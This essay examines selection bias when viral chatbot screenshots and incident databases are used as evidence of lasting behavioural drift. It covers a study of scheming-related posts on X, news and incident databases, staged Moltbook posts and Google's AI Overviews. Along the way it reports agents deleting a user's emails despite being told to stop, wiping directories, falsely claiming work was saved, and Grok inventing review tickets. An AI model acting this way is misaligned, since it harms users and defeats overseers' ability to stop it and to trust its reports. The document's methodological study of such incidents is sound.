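# Selection bias in viral chatbot incidents used as evidence of drift

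## What drift means and how public incidents came to be evidence for it

Selection bias occurs when the cases people see differ systematically from the cases they do not see. It is a particular problem for claims that some event, such as a hostile conversation or a user's mention of a shutdown, permanently changed a chatbot's behaviour. The evidence for such claims often comes from publicized incidents, which are episodes of odd or harmful behaviour that people know about through social media, the press or an incident database. Dramatic episodes reach the public far more readily than dull ones. Famous incidents may therefore be a poor guide to what chatbots usually do, and an even poorer guide to what causes them to change.

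### What shapes a chatbot's reply

A language model computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Software draws one piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The text available to the model at each step is its context window, which holds the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and any other text the software has added. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares the context window to a working memory.

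Most chatbots have a system prompt, which *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines as an input that the developer includes by default whenever someone uses the system through the developer's own interface. Companies rarely publish these prompts, as *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) notes, and they revise them from release to release.

Persistent memory is text that chatbot software keeps outside any one conversation and can insert into later ones. ChatGPT can draw on past chats and on "saved memories", details that it saves at the user's request or unprompted. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, saved memories are stored separately from the chat history, so deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it.

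Agents, which are models that can act through tools such as a code editor or a browser, often also have instruction files, which are plain text documents that the software loads at the start of a session. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users write some of these files and the model writes others, which contain notes on the user's corrections and preferences. According to Anthropic, the notes remain until the user or the model edits or deletes them. The agent software OpenClaw goes further by inviting the agent to update the file that describes its own character. The default version of that file, the *SOUL.md template*, ends with this invitation, which includes the line "This file is yours to evolve".

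A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that it uses to turn a context into a reply. Anything the model can state without help from its context comes from them. An ordinary chat doesn't change the weights, but it can affect a later model's weights if it is used in training. OpenAI, for example, may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves that setting on. Some deployed systems do keep learning from their own use, and *Position* (2026), which argues for continual reinforcement learning, examines several of them. Use can therefore change a model's weights in principle, but someone has to show that this happened for any particular chatbot.

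### Where a lasting change can sit

Drift is a change in a deployed model's behaviour that lasts beyond the exchange that set it off. The trigger is the event, message or condition that supposedly caused the change. A lasting change must be stored in the conversation's context, in saved memory or instruction files, or in the model's weights. This definition concerns only behaviour. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) likewise measures what it calls persona drift as a shift in the observable manner of a model's replies, and does not assume that the model has a lasting self that could have changed.

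A change in the context lasts only as long as the conversation. Ding and colleagues studied this kind of drift in 57 long sessions, mostly coding work, that volunteers had donated. They copied a session at various points, asked the copy an unrelated question and then discarded it, so that the question could not affect the session itself. A model asked for its favourite programming language might reply that it has no preferences in a fresh chat, but answer Python deep in a real session. On one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower on a 0-to-3 scale of assistant-like manner than they did after filler text of equal length.

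Long sessions outgrow the context window, so the software periodically replaces older text with a summary. This did not reliably undo the change in the models' manner. A single short exchange reminding the model of its role restored the original manner in nearly all the models measured, though placebo exchanges suggest that the exact reminder may matter little. In control runs, shuffled text and text from unrelated sessions shifted the models' manner about as much as the real session did, so no particular event was needed to trigger the drift.

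A change in saved memory or in an instruction file carries over into the user's or project's later sessions until someone deletes the memory or restores the file. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents that had no saved memories, neutral ones or biased ones, with five trials of each scenario. Biased memories pushed agents towards worse settings for their tool calls in every model tested, while neutral memories had little effect.

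Resets of this kind can also be incomplete. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, rewrote an agent's self-description file to favour quick, decisive answers and let the agent accumulate memories of users who rewarded speed. Tallam then restored the original file but kept the memories. A second model scored the agent's decisiveness at 2.0 with the original file and no memories, 7.0 with the edited file and the memories, and 5.4 after the restoration. About two thirds of the shift therefore survived, since (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68. The exact figure is unreliable because the experiment used only five test tasks and one model family, but the mechanism is simple and believable. An investigator who checked only the file would have concluded that the agent was back to normal.

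A change in the weights would affect everyone who uses that copy of the model, even in new sessions and with memory switched off. Undoing it means returning to an earlier copy or training again, which for a commercial chatbot only the developer can do. It is also the hardest kind of change to detect, because in practice people can observe it only through the model's behaviour, whereas anyone with access to an instruction file can compare two versions line by line.

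### Things that resemble drift

A chatbot picks each piece of text partly at random, so the same model can give different replies to the same question. Agents' success rates vary substantially across repeated trials of identical tasks, which is why *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) treats single runs as unreliable. One alarming reply may therefore be a rare output from a model that has not changed.

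The user may also have asked for the behavior. If someone tells a chatbot to speak as a trapped machine and it says it wants to escape, it is following instructions, but a screenshot that crops out the request hides this. Role-play would become drift only if the chatbot continued it after the user had ended it.

Companies also alter their products while people are using them. A developer-side change is a new model version, system prompt or setting that the company introduces, as opposed to a change caused by use. A new version trained partly on users' chats still counts as developer-side, since the company chose to train and release it. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, added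 a system prompt instruction that limited the length of replies, and, on March 26, shipped a bug. Once a session had been idle for more than an hour, the bug caused the software to delete the model's older reasoning at every later turn.

The bug is a useful test of the definition because the behavior had a trigger and persisted, yet the cause was faulty code around the model. A user who left a session idle for an hour would have returned to a forgetful, repetitive agent, and it would have stayed that way until the session ended. Anthropic's API, which other software uses to access the same models, was unaffected. Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the reports from normal variation in user feedback, and its internal tests did not initially reproduce the problems, so an outsider with only a screenshot had little chance of identifying the cause.

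### The four facts a drift claim needs

To establish drift, an investigator needs to know what the trigger was, how the model behaved before and after it, and whether the new behaviour persisted once the trigger was gone. The comparison has to use similar inputs, preferably repeated many times, or chance variation could explain the difference. To identify the trigger, the investigator has to examine everything in the context, including text the user never saw.

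Drift differs from a passing reaction in that it persists, and checking where the behaviour persists also helps to locate the change. Behaviour that disappears in a new conversation probably came from the context of the old one. If it continues in new conversations but doesn't appear on other people's accounts, the likely source is saved memory or an instruction file. If it appears on other accounts too, the company may have changed the weights or something else, and finding out which requires a record of what it released and when.

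In an invented case, a user spends an evening planning a garden with a chatbot and mentions that the company will soon retire the model. The chatbot replies that it no longer cares about gardens and wants people to remember it. The user posts a screenshot of the reply with a caption saying the chatbot has been like this ever since it heard the news, and thousands of people share the post.

The picture shows only the chatbot's behaviour after the supposed trigger. The user's caption is the only evidence for the trigger and for the behaviour's persistence, and nobody has recorded how the chatbot answered such remarks before. The user might have asked for a melancholy robot gardener an hour earlier, or a saved memory from last month might mention a fondness for sad science fiction. Even a share link, a web address from the provider that displays the stored conversation, might not show whether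 a saved memory played a part, because OpenAI leaves out the list of memory sources that contributed to a reply when a ChatGPT user shares a conversation this way.

Better records do exist, such as the audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls that Stella Laurenzo published during the Claude Code complaints. InfoQ (2026) reported that the files showed a shift from researching first towards editing first, and that the symptoms closely matched Anthropic's later account, although that account did not confirm every claim in the audit. The audit compared behaviour before and after the shift, but finding the causes still required the company's own records.

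### Why researchers turn to public incidents

Researchers have decent reasons to use screenshots, even though a screenshot establishes little. Laboratory tests are usually short, and many of the changes they look for would take a long time to appear. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes an agent that worked reliably for weeks and then got worse after the software condensed its memory. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that gradual drift can unfold over hundreds or thousands of interactions without a detectable anomaly at any one step. It cites simulations that put substantial divergence at around 1,000 interactions, though it treats that figure as accurate only to an order of magnitude. A good score on a short test doesn't rule out later drift, since most of the models in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) did extremely well on single-turn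 benchmarks and many still drifted under the pressure of a long context. If the trigger is also rare, laboratory tests may never produce it.

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, collect criticisms of artificial experiments on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what users or developers want. Models may detect that they are being tested, and the prompts may encourage them to play an evil machine. An experiment designed to elicit a behaviour also cannot show how common it is in ordinary use, whereas public transcripts at least come from that use.

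Logs of real deployments would be the obvious alternative, but companies hold them, mostly in private and often for limited periods. Ezell and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 policy of keeping inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer when it detects violations of its usage rules. They also find that public incident databases lack the activity logs and system details needed to identify a cause. Outsiders therefore work with what has become public, and an incident can come to be treated as evidence as one author cites another. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) list an OpenClaw agent's published attack on a programmer among "documented cases of personality drift", and because of it they did not let their own agents edit their character files. But in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*,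 the programmer treats the agent's editing of its own character file as one unproven explanation among several, and notes that most of the agent's activity logs are missing.

Selection bias enters well before anyone writes a paper, because incident databases draw heavily on news reports. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect news reports to favour episodes that are novel, emotive, centred on a human story or measurably harmful. To address this, they searched the social network X directly and identified 698 scheming-related incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, among more than 183,420 transcripts.

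Dividing one number by the other gives 0.38%, but this figure doesn't measure how often conversations involve scheming, because the researchers gathered the posts with search terms related to scheming, and people had chosen to post them. The right denominator is the number of conversations in which the behaviour could have occurred, whether or not anyone posted them, and only the companies are in a position to count those. Forty screenshots of a chatbot threatening its users would be alarming if they came from a thousand conversations, and much less so if they came from a billion. Showing that a particular trigger, such as talk of a shutdown, causes drift also requires knowing how often drift follows such talk and how often it appears without it.

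## How an odd conversation becomes a public incident

An odd reply goes through several steps before a researcher can cite it. The user has to notice it, save a copy and post it. Other people have to share the post, a journalist may then write about it, and a database may add the story to its list. Most odd replies drop out at one of these steps, and those that remain are not a random sample.

Mild preferences at each step can produce a large bias, because the chance that a conversation reaches a wide public is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users are three times as likely to notice a threatening reply as a dull change in tone, three times as likely to save it once they notice it, and three times as likely to post it once they save it, and that readers are three times as likely to share it. The threat is then 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 times as likely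 to reach a wide public. If dull changes were 80 times as common as threats, the public would see about equal numbers of each.

### Noticing, saving and posting

Users mostly notice behaviour that conflicts with something they were relying on. One user asked a Claude coding agent twice whether it had really saved some files to disk, and it said yes both times. The files existed only in its context window, and the data was lost when the software condensed the context. Grok, xAI's chatbot, told another user about review queues and ticket numbers for edits the user had submitted to Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia. None of these existed, but Grok kept referring to them for months, and there would have been no incident to report if the user had lost interest after a week.

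Both cases come from the collection of Shaffer Shane and colleagues. The researchers found no clear examples of unfaithful reasoning, in which a model's stated reasoning differs from the process that produced its answer, but they suspect that users rarely spot it outside an experiment. Its absence from the collection is therefore weak evidence that it is rare.

Drift is harder to notice than a single bad reply because the user has to remember how the chatbot behaved before. It is also harder to document, since few people save a conversation in which the chatbot behaved normally. A share link usually preserves more of the conversation than a screenshot. A screenshot can show an agent working outside a chat window and often comes with the user's explanation, but people can doctor a screenshot or stage what it shows. Neither normally shows the system prompt.

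Many more cases are lost because users never post them. Confidentiality may prevent developers from sharing transcripts from work, and less technical users may not realise that they have seen anything unusual. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched X, where many users work in technology or follow AI closely. Their collection is therefore much more likely to include a coding agent that deletes a database than a companion chatbot that slowly becomes colder towards a lonely user.

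### What a search of X can find

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. They searched X directly, so they collected incidents at the posting stage, before journalists had selected which ones to cover. Their search covered October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026, and required each post to mention AI, include an image or share link, and contain either a term related to scheming or an expression of shock, fear or surprise.

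| Stage | Number left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 | – |
| Posts that passed a quick screening by a language model | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts that scored at least 5 out of 9 for credible evidence | 895 | 0.49% |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 | 78% |

The search favoured dramatic posts because its list of reactions included "terrifying", "holy crap", "Skynet" and the skull emoji. A screenshot posted with the comment "ChatGPT has been a bit curt since March" would have matched neither list. The search still picked up some calm posts because the scheming list included bland words such as "problem" and "feedback". That list also included "shut down" and "switched off", which made posts mentioning a shutdown more likely to be collected. Anyone using this collection to study whether talk of a shutdown changes a chatbot's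 behaviour would have to allow for that.

The researchers designed the quick screening to rate borderline posts higher. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the surviving posts. A score of 0 meant that a post was irrelevant or had no transcript, and 1 meant a clear mundane error or a user who had engineered the behaviour. A 3 meant that an innocent explanation was at least as plausible as scheming. A 5 meant that clear evidence made scheming-related behaviour the more plausible explanation, even if that evidence was partial or the behaviour minor. A 7 required evidence that would concern a sceptical expert, and a 9 required an unambiguous and serious case. The researchers told the model to choose the lower score when unsure and to ignore the user's alarmed tone. Ignoring tone reduces the effect of drama on the scores, but it can't recover calm posts that the search never collected.

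To check the scoring, two human experts rated 52 posts. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance), where disagreement is the average squared gap between two scores. A three-point gap therefore counts nine times as much as a one-point gap. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between Claude and their consensus. The comparison slightly favors Claude, because a consensus of two people varies less than one person's scores.

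These figures are respectable, but they give only limited support to the total of 698. The researchers chose the 52 posts to include some with scheming-related behaviour and some without, and a wide spread of scores makes a high kappa easier to reach even when raters often differ by a point. In the full collection, 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counted. If a stricter rater had scored each of those one point lower, 182 incidents would have remained. The raters also saw only the posts, so their agreement can't show whether the posts were accurate.

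A more basic problem for studying drift is that the researchers were looking for scheming, so they scored what a system did in an episode and had no reason to require evidence of how it behaved before or afterwards. Their incidents could therefore include systems that had not changed and miss some that had become worse. The Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 concerned a real, lasting change, but a screenshot of a forgetful coding agent would probably have scored 1, as a mundane error.

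### The rise in reported incidents

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month of the study to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that passed the quick screening rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts that mentioned AI and expressed a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, from 151,683 to 192,479. The upward trend in incidents remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for the number of posts in each group, so more talk about AI can't explain the whole rise.

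Several explanations remain, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues do not choose between them. Models may have become more inclined to misbehave, or more capable of it. People may also have been using agents more. Several popular agent products appeared during the study, including OpenClaw in November 2025, and more use creates more chances for something to go wrong, even if each agent is as reliable as before.

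Reporting habits may also have changed. If users learned to attach a clear screenshot and explain the context, more posts would reach a score of 5 without any change in the chatbots or in the number of posts. The statistical controls would miss this because they count posts but don't measure the quality of the evidence in them. The two OpenClaw stories that attracted the most attention also came in the last month. In one, the agent published an attack on a programmer, and in the other, an agent deleted a Meta employee's emails. Either story could have prompted other users to post episodes they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

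The Centre now runs a continuing count, the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the number in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). The total for 2026 had passed 1,600 by then, and software developers had posted most of the cases, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026).

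These figures don't fit steady growth well. If July's total was a little over 300, June's was probably a little over 150. But the total for the 32 days to March 12 was already 319. Unless the observatory changed its method, the monthly count roughly halved between late winter and June and then doubled again. People surely didn't halve their use of AI in the spring. Models may have improved and then got worse, but I would expect a count of voluntary posts to swing like this anyway, as new products come out and users become more or less interested in posting about them.

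### What people pass on

Once a post is public, its reach depends on whether strangers share it. In *What Makes Online Content Viral?*, Berger and Milkman (2012) studied nearly 7,000 New York Times articles to see which ones reached the newspaper's most-emailed list. Articles that evoked arousing emotions were more likely to make the list, even after the researchers controlled for how prominently the newspaper had displayed them. A one-standard-deviation increase in the anger an article evoked raised its odds of making the list by 34%, and the same increase in awe raised them by 30%. The same increase in sadness, which tends to make people less active, lowered the odds by 16%.

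In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady and colleagues (2017) analysed 563,312 Twitter messages about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word that was both moral and emotional was associated with about 20% more retweets. However, in *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) found that the pattern did not hold consistently in other collections of tweets.

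The best evidence on cause and effect comes from experiments by the news site Upworthy, which randomly showed readers different headlines for the same story. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson et al., 2023) analysed about 105,000 of these headline variations, with a total of 5.7 million clicks. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% in relative terms, for example from 1.40% to about 1.43%.

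All three studies tested human-written content, mostly news and political messages, not chatbot transcripts. Their results also partly disagree. Berger and Milkman found that readers shared positive articles more than negative ones overall, while negative words drew more clicks at Upworthy. Both results may be right, since clicking and sharing are different acts. I would not apply any of the percentages to chatbot screenshots, but the general direction is plausible, because a chatbot that threatens someone arouses anger or fear, while one whose answers have become vaguer does not.

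The posts on X were spread very unevenly across incidents. Of the 895 credible posts that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found, 112 concerned a single event, in which an OpenClaw agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user told it to stop. The user was Summer Yue, a director at Meta who works on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The irony probably helped the story spread. The next most reported event, in which Claude deleted a user's home directory, had 11 posts. Six other users lost data to Claude in separate events between December and March, and each of those events had one post. At least 600 of the 698 incidents appeared in only one credible post.

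### How the press and the databases choose

Journalists select again from the incidents that have already spread, and they need an example that readers can picture. To illustrate the observatory's figures, Eastern Eye described an agent that removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class so that its user could have the place. The agent later apologised but couldn't restore the stranger's position. This story has a victim and a motive, while most of the year's cases came from developers at work and would be harder to tell as stories.

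Retelling can also turn a count into a rate. Common Dreams, a US news site, wrote of chatbots disobeying commands "nearly five times as often as they did in October". The researchers had found nearly five times as many incidents in posts on X. They acknowledge that, without a denominator, this figure can't show how often models misbehave.

Incident databases reflect these choices because they rely heavily on the news. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue with human editors, added 148 entries between May and July 2026. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns readers not to treat clusters of these entries as measures of how often harm occurs. The batch contains many entries from Kosovo because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated media around an election there and worked backwards through the local press. That search preserved cases that the international press had largely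 ignored, but searches like it can also make incidents seem to be increasing when an editor has only looked more closely.

The database is also slow. Its entry for the deletion of Yue's emails gives the date February 23, 2026, but first appeared in the May to July batch, more than two months later. The 112 posts about the event on X all appeared within 17 days. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the database captured only a small fraction of the incidents in their collection, though they give no percentage. They attribute this to news reports favouring less technical stories, since many of the cases were technical.

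Later analysis can't fix these omissions. An MIT tracker uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, so it can contain only what the database's editors included. Even the severity of the recorded cases is uncertain. Two experts independently rated the harm in 10 incidents for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), and their agreement was low (weighted kappa 0.31). The sample was tiny, but both experts had read the same reports under the same instructions.

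The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which depends on the news even more directly. Its home page calls it an "automated media discourse monitor". The software groups news stories and classifies them as describing either an incident, where harm has occurred, or a hazard, where harm could occur. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) analyses 14 themes and finds that some gained a larger share of coverage over time, while others lost share or came and went. A theme can therefore shrink in the monitor because journalists have moved on to other subjects.

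The monitor lists the Centre's entire collection of nearly 700 cases as one incident, OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm*, based on 15 web stories. All 15 covered the same study, but the software labelled 14 of them as incidents and the other as a hazard, on the grounds that nobody had reported direct harm. In August the monitor added the observatory's July total as another entry, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). One entry may therefore represent one conversation or several hundred, and some of those conversations may also have their own entries.

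### How publicity produces further incidents

Publicity creates new incidents as well as selecting among existing ones, because readers try to recreate what they have read about. In February 2024, Futurism reported that Microsoft's chatbot Copilot would call itself SupremacyAGI and demand worship when users gave it a prompt that was circulating online. The prompt supplied the name and mentioned a legal duty to worship the chatbot, so Copilot was elaborating on what it had been given. Anyone could paste in the same text and get an alarming screenshot. Microsoft called the behaviour an exploit.

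Copies like these can mislead an investigator, who might reasonably suspect a change in the model's weights or the company's settings when strange behaviour appears on many seemingly unconnected accounts. The accounts are connected if their owners all read the same post and pasted in the same words. A screenshot that leaves out the prompt hides that connection, so the copies look like independent confirmation.

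Shaffer Shane and colleagues guarded against part of this problem by telling their scoring model to give engineered behaviour a 0, but that works only when the post reveals the engineering. Their method for merging duplicates was designed to find several reports of one event, not recreations of it. It might merge a recreation with the original or count it as new, depending largely on the recreation's date and wording. Nobody knows what share of public incidents are copies. The share probably varies widely by type of incident, since anyone can repeat a strange prompt but few people would let an agent delete their emails just to reproduce an incident.

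Old stories can also be counted as new incidents. The researchers' software grouped five posts about the coding service Replit, and on review the researchers split them into five incidents. They described one as a round-up of several agents' failures, another as a later report of a database deletion already on the list, and a third as a follow-up to a wiped codebase that was also on the list. The database deletion was in the news in July 2025, months before the study began. A few repeats make little difference to a total of 698, but a claim of drift may rest on only two or three cases, and a repeated report could then look like the same failure happening again.

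Readers also learn what to look for. Someone who has read about an agent ignoring a command to stop may recognise a similar episode in their own work that they would once have attributed to a glitch. Even when such reports are genuine, they make the behaviour seem to have become more common after the first story, when only people's attention had changed.

### The changes this path would hide

Slow drift is the least likely to become public, because no single moment is worth a screenshot. In the sessions that Ding and colleagues studied, for example, a coding agent acquired a favourite programming language. A user might find that charming or slightly odd, but hardly anyone would consider it an incident.

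Some drift has real effects but is dull. For example, biased memories can lead to worse tool settings, which may only make a search return too few documents or a job take longer than it should. Users who notice will probably blame the software, change the setting and carry on. If they do post about it, a monitor built to find scheming should classify the post as a mundane error, which is correct under its rules.

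Drift in a confidential deployment can be serious and well documented without becoming public. A company whose internal agent changes its behaviour after months of work on private code may have every log needed to find the cause, but its staff can't post them. Companies have privately reported some incidents to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which included them in its analysis alongside cases from public documents and its own tests (METR, 2026).

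Drift can also go unnoticed because the user likes it. If a chatbot agrees with its user a little more each week, the user has no reason to complain, and someone who starts using it later never saw how it behaved before.

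## Cropped, staged and fabricated transcripts

A transcript can be misleading however it became public. A cropped transcript leaves out something that shaped the reply, such as earlier turns, a saved memory or custom instructions (standing directions the user writes for the chatbot). In a staged transcript, a person prompted the behaviour and presented it as spontaneous. A fabricated transcript shows output that the chatbot never produced.

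An investigator can discard a fabricated transcript. A staged one still shows that the model will produce such a reply when someone asks for it, which may matter for safety, but it isn't evidence that the model changed. A cropped transcript is harder to handle because every visible word may be genuine, and the person who posted it may have cropped it only to fit a phone screen.

### Why cropping matters most for drift

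A cropped transcript is good enough for some purposes. If a chatbot explains how to build a weapon, the reply is dangerous whatever came before it. Evidence of drift must also show the trigger and the earlier behaviour, which cropping removes, as with the gardening chatbot.

Custom instructions can imitate drift especially well. They apply to all of a user's chats, and plans such as Plus and Pro allow up to 5,000 characters, enough to describe a whole personality. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* states that changes take effect immediately, even in existing conversations, although another answer on the same page says they apply only to future ones. If the first statement is right, a user could add an instruction halfway through a chat, and the chatbot might turn cold from one message to the next with nothing in the conversation to explain it.

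Even an honest user who can see the whole conversation may not know everything the model had in its context. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. It may list sources below a reply, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show everything that shaped the reply.

### What each kind of record can prove

A good record is hard to fake and preserves most of the context. The formats below are in rough order from weakest to strongest, though a share link and an export have different strengths.

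| Format | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | What a reply supposedly looked like | Anyone can edit the image, or the web page before capturing it |
| Screen recording | How the reply appeared, plus earlier turns and settings if the user opens them | The user can alter the page or start recording after the trigger |
| Share link | That the provider stored this text as part of a conversation | It can leave out most of what shaped the reply |
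| Full export | The user's chat history and custom instructions, so behaviour before and after a supposed trigger | The user holds the files and can edit them |
| Server log | The exact input, model version and settings, if the company recorded them | The company decides what to keep and what to release |

The text on a share-link page generally can't be doctored, because the provider displays its own stored copy. The address still needs checking, since a look-alike site could display anything.

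A genuine link can still omit important context. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a user can sometimes share a single reply without the rest of the conversation. A link from a personal account shows the conversation as it stood when the user created or last updated the link. If the chatbot returned to normal ten messages later, the link may not show it, and a passing reaction could look like a lasting change. Viewers also don't see the user's custom instructions or the list of memory sources. Someone could therefore use custom instructions to make ChatGPT play a resentful machine, ask it an innocent question and share a genuine link that doesn't show those instructions.

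An export can fill some of these gaps. It includes the custom instructions and, for each shared conversation, the identifiers of the link and the original conversation. An investigator can check the exported text against the public link, then use the export for the surrounding context. The link doesn't display the custom instructions, however, so this check wouldn't reveal whether the user had edited them in the export. The investigator should also save a copy of the linked page, because the page disappears if the user deletes the link, the conversation or the account.

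Server logs could settle most of these questions, but outsiders usually have to accept the company's account of what its logs show, as Google asked the public to do in 2024.

### Google's AI Overviews, May 2024

In May 2024 Google extended AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, to everyone in the United States. People soon posted many screenshots of absurd or dangerous answers on social media. Google replied publicly that a very large number of these were fake. It said that the supposed overviews about depression, leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant had never appeared.

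Google admitted that other results were real. Some overviews repeated jokes from discussion forums, such as the advice to use glue to stick cheese to pizza. Another answered the question "How many rocks should I eat?" Practically nobody had typed that question before the screenshots spread, and few web pages considered it seriously. The overview relied on and linked to a satirical article on the subject that a geological software company had republished. Google also reported nonsensical new searches that seemed designed to produce errors. Those searches would count as staging if the people responsible presented the results as ordinary answers.

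The company found content policy violations on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. Unlike the screenshots, this figure relates the number of violations to the number of queries. The rate would still allow up to about 143 violations per billion such queries, enough to supply a week of alarming screenshots. It covers only harmful, obscene or otherwise prohibited content, so it doesn't measure how often overviews were wrong. It also counts each distinct query once, so it doesn't measure how many people saw a bad answer.

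Google reached this verdict about its own product during an embarrassing week, and its reply included neither logs nor a count of the fakes. Its admissions about rocks and glue are more convincing than its denials because they went against its interest. Google suggested that people check suspicious screenshots by running the search themselves, but by then it had made more than a dozen technical changes, including limits on satire and user-generated content, so a real overview might no longer have appeared. Anyone who compared results from before and after those changes would have found a lasting difference in behaviour, but it came from changes Google made partly in response to the publicity.

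### The viral posts on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum, opened in late January 2026 and was supposed to accept posts only from AI agents, most of which ran on OpenClaw. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of posts in which agents proposed a secret language, founded a religion or declared humanity obsolete. If the posts were signs of drift, contact with other agents was the obvious trigger to suspect.

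Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk nonprofit, investigated the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* quotes his finding that two were linked to people marketing AI messaging apps and the third showed a post that did not exist. ETV Bharat's *The Curious Case Of 'AI-Only' Social Platform Moltbook* (2026) adds that one agent was advertising Claude Connection, an app made by the agent's creator.

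The third screenshot was apparently fabricated. The other two look staged, but the link to a marketer doesn't prove it. The owner may have dictated the post, or may have mentioned the app in the agent's configuration and left the content to the agent. The Verge's *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* reported only that humans seemed to have written or at least directed some of the viral posts.

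Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, shared a post that called for spaces where humans couldn't watch. According to Business Today (2026), MIT Technology Review reported that a human pretending to be a bot had written it. Complex's *Moltbook, a Social Network Platform for AI, Reportedly Had Humans Influencing It* reports that a man named Peter Girnus claimed to have written the post in 20 minutes. His claim calls for as much caution as the original post, because people also like to share stories about someone fooling a famous researcher.

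Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reports that Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz gained access that let him pose as any agent and edit any existing post. While that flaw was open, even a post on the live site was weak evidence that an agent had written it. Users could also stage posts without hacking. The Daily Dot's *Is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, actually real?* describes a user who posted screenshots of themselves directing a bot to announce a plan to "overthrow humanity".

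The famous Moltbook posts weren't typical of what did well on the site. Of the early top posts listed in thezvi's *Welcome to Moltbook*, several promoted cryptocurrencies, two claimed authority over the other agents, and one tested whether posting worked.

### Li's timing study

Stewart checked a few posts by hand. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to detect human influence across the whole site, using 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents over fourteen days. OpenClaw agents wake on a timer, called a heartbeat, and Moltbook's instructions told them to wait at least four hours between visits. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at regular intervals, and that human prompting would make those intervals irregular.

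The measure is the coefficient of variation (CoV), the standard deviation of the intervals between an agent's posts divided by their mean. Intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a CoV of about 0.2. Intervals of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours have the same mean but a CoV of about 1.4. Li treated a CoV below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1.0 as a sign of human influence.

Only the 9,838 agents with at least five posts could be scored. Of these, 15.3% fell in the autonomous range, 54.8% in the human-influenced range and 29.9% in between. The autonomous and human-influenced groups make up 2.7% and 9.6% of all 55,932 agents, so Li's study leaves most of the agents unclassified.

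Li then looked for the origins of six viral themes by finding the first post or comment that contained certain keywords. Li also compared each theme's prevalence before and after a shutdown. Moltbook had gone offline because of the security flaw, and owners had to renew their agents' access when it returned. Li classed a theme as probably human-seeded if its first author had a CoV above 1.0 or if its prevalence fell by more than half after the restart, with an exception for topics that Moltbook's own instructions had suggested.

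| Theme | Timing of first author | Fall after restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.53-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism, a crab-themed religion | Irregular | 2.88-fold | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.48-fold | Human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | In between (CoV 0.881) | 7.22-fold | Human-seeded |
| Talk of "my human" | Unknown | 3.93-fold | Suggested by the platform |
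| Secret languages | Unknown | 1.55-fold | Mixed |

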